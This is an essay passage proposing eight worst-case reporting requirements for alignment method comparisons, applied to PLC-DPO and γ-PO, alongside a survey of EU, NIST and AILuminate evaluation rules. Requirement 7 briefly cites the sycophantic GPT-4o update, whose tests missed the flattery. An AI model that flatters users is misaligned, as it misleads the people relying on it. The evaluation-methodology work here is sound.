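The EU's AI Act is binding, but it covers little alignment research. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to tell the organisations using it how accurate it is. "When appropriate", the provider must also describe its performance for the specific people or groups it is meant for. Annex IV requires the technical documentation for regulators to give both the overall accuracy and the accuracy for those groups. These duties start to apply in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety checks. None of them requires a worst-case figure. The Act also exempts models developed solely for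 research, so it wouldn't apply to a paper that compares training methods.

In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as voluntary guidance for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI systems. The draft's three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement does not specify that reports should include a breakdown of the results or a worst case. In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST proposes a statistical model that often measures the uncertainty in benchmark results more precisely than current techniques. The model also estimates how difficult each question is and how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. NIST tried this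 approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

Nine countries and the EU have built on the NIST draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). This guidance is also voluntary, and is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. It recommends that they measure the components of a skill separately, state what they have left out, and check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It mainly covers tests of what models can do, and does not cover the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of how models tend to behave and adversarial tests of their safeguards, and therefore much of alignment research. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), is broader and proposes general principles of disclosure for developers, governments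 and independent researchers.

The closest existing scheme to a worst-case report for alignment is AILuminate, a voluntary chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It grades each chatbot overall and on each of twelve hazards, such as hate, self-harm and violent crime, so a reader can easily find the worst grade. But most of the grades are relative to reference models, which creates the same problem as a win rate against a weak baseline. To earn the second-highest grade, a chatbot must give less than half as many unsafe answers as the reference. If the reference gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts about one hazard and 1% about another, a chatbot could earn this grade for both hazards with 4.9% unsafe answers on the first and 0.4% on the second.

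| Rule or proposal | Binding? | Who it covers | Results it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | No | Researchers and organisations that evaluate AI | Breakdown and item-level results |
| *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* | No | Benchmark authors and evaluators | Item-level results along with totals |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 and Annex IV | Yes, from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | Total and breakdown by groups of people |
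| AI 800-2 draft, as announced by NIST | No | Developers, deployers and outside evaluators | No particular summary |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | No | Outside evaluators | Separate results for components of a skill |
| AILuminate | No | Chatbots that take the test | Total and breakdown by hazard |

### Eight requirements

The following list draws on these proposals and on the problems in the comparisons described so far, but it is not a published standard. It is meant for papers and release reports that compare a trained model with a baseline over several cells.

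1. Authors should fix the cells before testing, in a dated public list, and note every later change. Otherwise they can improve a result by leaving cells out. If Cho and colleagues had omitted a single cell, the one with Qwen, Nectar and MT-Bench, PLC-DPO would have come first on the worst cell as well as on the mean. They included it, but readers usually can't tell whether authors have dropped a cell.

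2. They should publish the full table, with the number of prompts, the judge and the training seeds for every cell. The same score can be strong or weak evidence depending on these details, as with γ-PO's two cells at 42.5.

3. They should state the weights behind every average. Equal weights are also a choice, and a reader who expects a different mixture of uses needs to know that the average doesn't apply to it.

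4. They should name the worst cell and give an interval that allows for the number of cells. A reader can then see whether the loss is larger than chance would produce in a table of that size.

5. They should report a tail average, such as the mean of the worst tenth of the cells, and count the cells below, level with and above the baseline. These figures distinguish a method that fails once from one that fails often.

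6. They should test the worst cell again, with new prompts and new training runs. The score that made it the worst cell is probably too low, and a new score doesn't have this bias.

7. They should list what they didn't test, including missing combinations in the table and relevant behaviours for which they had no test. Readers may otherwise take a good worst-cell result as a guarantee for conditions that nobody tried. OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update looked good partly because none of them measured sycophancy.

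8. They should release item-level results. Readers can then look for failures that the authors didn't think of, as in the bAbI example. For win rates, each record should contain the prompt, both answers, the judge's verdict for each order in which it saw them, and the seeds of both models.

If authors meet only one of these requirements, it should probably be the full table, because readers can use it to calculate an average with any cell weights, find the worst cell and its interval, and work out the tail average and the counts. They can't derive the advance list, the new test or the item-level results from the table, so the authors have to provide those. Readers can spot missing combinations in a table, but may not notice that it omits a whole kind of behaviour.

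### The form filled in for PLC-DPO and γ-PO

The next table applies the requirements to the two methods with the best worst-cell results in the 57-cell comparison. Some entries come directly from Cho and colleagues, and others are calculated from their published cells. A cell counts as clearly below or above DPO if its whole interval, widened to allow for 57 cells, is on one side of 50.

| Requirement | PLC-DPO | γ-PO |
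|---|---|---|
| Cells fixed in advance | GAP: not stated | GAP: not stated |
| Full table | 57 cells | 57 cells |
| Prompts per cell | 80, 805 or 2,000; GAP: not stated for Evol-Instruct | 80, 805 or 2,000; GAP: not stated for Evol-Instruct |
| Judge | Skywork-Reward-V2, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a check on two cells | Skywork-Reward-V2, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a check on two cells |
| Training runs | One for the main table; three seeds in a separate check on UltraFeedback | One; GAP: no repeats |
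| Stated weights | Equal for every cell | Equal for every cell |
| Mean with equal weight per cell; per prompt; per training dataset | 60.5; 60.2; 58.9 | 49.7; 49.9; 49.6 |
| Worst cell and its interval | 41.2 (23 to 60): Nectar, Qwen, MT-Bench | 42.5 (37 to 48): HH-Golden, Llama, HH-RLHF; 42.5 (24 to 61): Nectar, Qwen, Vicuna |
| Mean of the six lowest cells | 47.4 | 43.9 |
| Cells below, level with and above DPO | 8; 0; 49 | 30; 3; 24 |
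| Cells clearly below and clearly above DPO | 0; 29 | 1; 1 |
| New test of the worst cell | GAP: none | GAP: none |
| List of what was not tested | GAP: no list; 27 of 84 combinations missing | GAP: no list; 27 of 84 combinations missing |
| Item-level results | GAP: none in the paper | GAP: none in the paper |

The two methods look about equally risky by their worst-cell scores of 41.2 and 42.5, but PLC-DPO does better on the rest of the form. It is clearly better than DPO in 29 cells and clearly worse in none. γ-PO has one clear win (66.4, with Qwen) and one clear loss (42.5, with Llama), both on HH-RLHF prompts after training on HH-Golden. A developer who wanted to use γ-PO with that dataset would need to test it on the base model they planned to deploy.

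PLC-DPO's 29 clear wins are also concentrated in two datasets. UltraFeedback and HH-Golden account for 14 each, while the 21 cells from Nectar and ORPO-mix account for only one. Those 28 wins come from six PLC-DPO models, each compared with a single DPO model, so they amount to far fewer than 28 independent successes. Most of the gains are large and consistent enough that another training run would probably not reverse them, but the number of clear wins could easily change.

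The lack of repeated runs is therefore one of the more serious gaps in the form. The three-seed check covers PLC-DPO on three test sets, but not the one where it did worst, and it leaves out γ-PO. Other gaps would be easy to fill. Reporting how many Evol-Instruct prompts there were would take one number. For 13 of the 27 missing combinations, Cho and colleagues had already trained the models, so they would only need to generate and judge more answers.

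A list of what Cho and colleagues didn't test would include general capability. All their comparisons use preferences between answers or ratings of answers, so a method could make a model worse at arithmetic without the table showing it. Safety is also hard to judge from these results, because HH-RLHF contains both ordinary requests for help and attempts to obtain harmful answers. Cho and colleagues took the first 805 test examples by ID and don't report how many were of each kind, so a high win rate there could mean safer answers, more helpful ones, or both.

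### Cost

Many of these requirements take little extra work, because researchers already have the information. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes this point about model responses, which evaluators have to generate anyway. Someone has to convert, check and upload the files, but releasing them requires no new computation. In the 57-cell comparison, each method has about 45,000 verdicts if Evol-Instruct has 805 prompts. All the answers from the six methods and DPO would take up roughly half a gigabyte if an answer averages 1,500 characters. A long table can go in an appendix or online, as Burnell and colleagues suggest for detailed breakdowns.

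Additional training takes much longer. The 57 cells required ten models for each of the six methods and ten for DPO, or 70 in total. Cho and colleagues give a training time of about eight hours for a 7B model on UltraFeedback, so 70 models would take around 560 hours on one pair of graphics cards. Using three seeds for every model would add 1,120 hours, or almost 47 days. The list therefore calls for authors to report how many seeds they used, and for new runs only in the worst cell.

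Even this smaller request requires more than the two days needed to retrain PLC-DPO and DPO for PLC-DPO's worst cell. A fair retest would cover the worst cell of each of the six methods, because authors who retest only their own method correct for its bad luck but not for their rivals'. Several of these cells share a base model and dataset, so nine models would be enough, including the DPO baselines. This count uses only one cell where a method has two tied for worst. Training the nine models would take about 216 hours, or nine days, with three new seeds each, or three days with one new seed each. Three days seems reasonable for a project that has already used more than three weeks of computing time.

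A small research group may still lack the resources for worst-case testing. It should then write "not done" on the form, and reviewers should accept this if the paper makes modest claims. A company about to release a model to millions of people has less excuse. Burnell and colleagues take a similar view when they weigh the resources needed for detailed analysis against the possible consequences of a failure.

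### Cells chosen to flatter

Listing the cells in advance stops authors from dropping any after they see the results, but they can still choose easy ones from the start. Requiring them to report the worst cell may even encourage this, because the worst result tends to be better when a method is tested under fewer conditions. The interval corrects for the greater chance that a large table contains a bad result through luck, but not for the greater chance that it reveals a real weakness.

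Conferences or groups of researchers could agree on a common core of cells for each type of method. Authors could add other cells, but they would report the worst result in the core separately so that readers could compare it between papers. For methods that deal with faulty preference labels, the core should contain both noisy and relatively clean datasets, because a core with only noisy data would have missed ROPO's failure on Nectar.

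If the core is fixed, developers will tune their methods to it. Reviewers could reduce this problem by asking for one or two cells that the authors had not planned. They could also ask authors to include the conditions in which rival methods did best.

Authors can also make a method look better than it is by how they define the cells. If they put ten languages in one cell, the average hides a failure in Swahili. Splitting the data into hundreds of tiny cells makes the intervals so wide that almost no loss is clear. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance where possible, using a large and varied set of items, and correcting for multiple comparisons. Item-level results also help, because a sceptical reader can use them to divide the data differently.

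### Leaked test items

Publishing test items makes it easier for developers to train on them, deliberately or by accident, which may inflate later scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* responds that secrecy makes leaks harder to detect. When items are public, developers can remove them from their training data, and outsiders can look for signs that they didn't. The paper proposes three compromises: withholding some items for later tests, giving the data only to registered researchers who accept conditions of use, and releasing it after a fixed delay. It acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well these safeguards work.

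The objection is weak for a comparison like the one between PLC-DPO and γ-PO. Its test sets, including MT-Bench, Vicuna and AlpacaEval, were already public, so releasing the verdicts would reveal few new prompts. Releasing them could still help someone train a model to score well with that judge, which is a reason to check important results with a second judge.

The objection is much stronger for new safety tests. AILuminate keeps its official test prompts secret for this reason, and publishes a separate set for practice. NIST has also begun testing models on data that developers haven't seen, starting with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. When test data is secret, outsiders have to trust the organisation that runs the test, because they can't check the questions for errors or see whether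 a low score comes from a badly translated prompt. An independent auditor with full access could check both.

Some answers, such as working instructions for a weapon, are too dangerous to publish even if the prompts are already known. Authors could release the verdict for each prompt, with an identifier and the type of harm, and share the answers themselves only with approved researchers. Readers could still recalculate every summary statistic from the verdicts.

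### Failures in uses nobody cares about

A worst cell may represent conditions that no one will ever face. A developer who does not plan to train on Nectar would be mistaken to reject PLC-DPO because of its 41.2 there. Authors might also waste effort raising an irrelevant minimum, or make a method so conservative that it hardly differs from the baseline.

These are good arguments against a pass mark for the worst cell, but the requirements don't include one. Authors would have to name that cell so that each reader can decide whether it matters. They would also have to report their weights, but they could give a low weight to a condition they consider unimportant and explain why. A few failures, such as help with weapons, shouldn't be left to this kind of judgment. For these, a developer should set a limit in advance and not allow good results elsewhere to compensate.

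Authors should also decide which uses are irrelevant before they see the results, because they may be tempted to decide that nobody needed a cell once it has come out badly. They may also be poor judges of who needs it. A team without Swahili speakers, for example, could easily have dismissed ORPO's failures in that language as unimportant.
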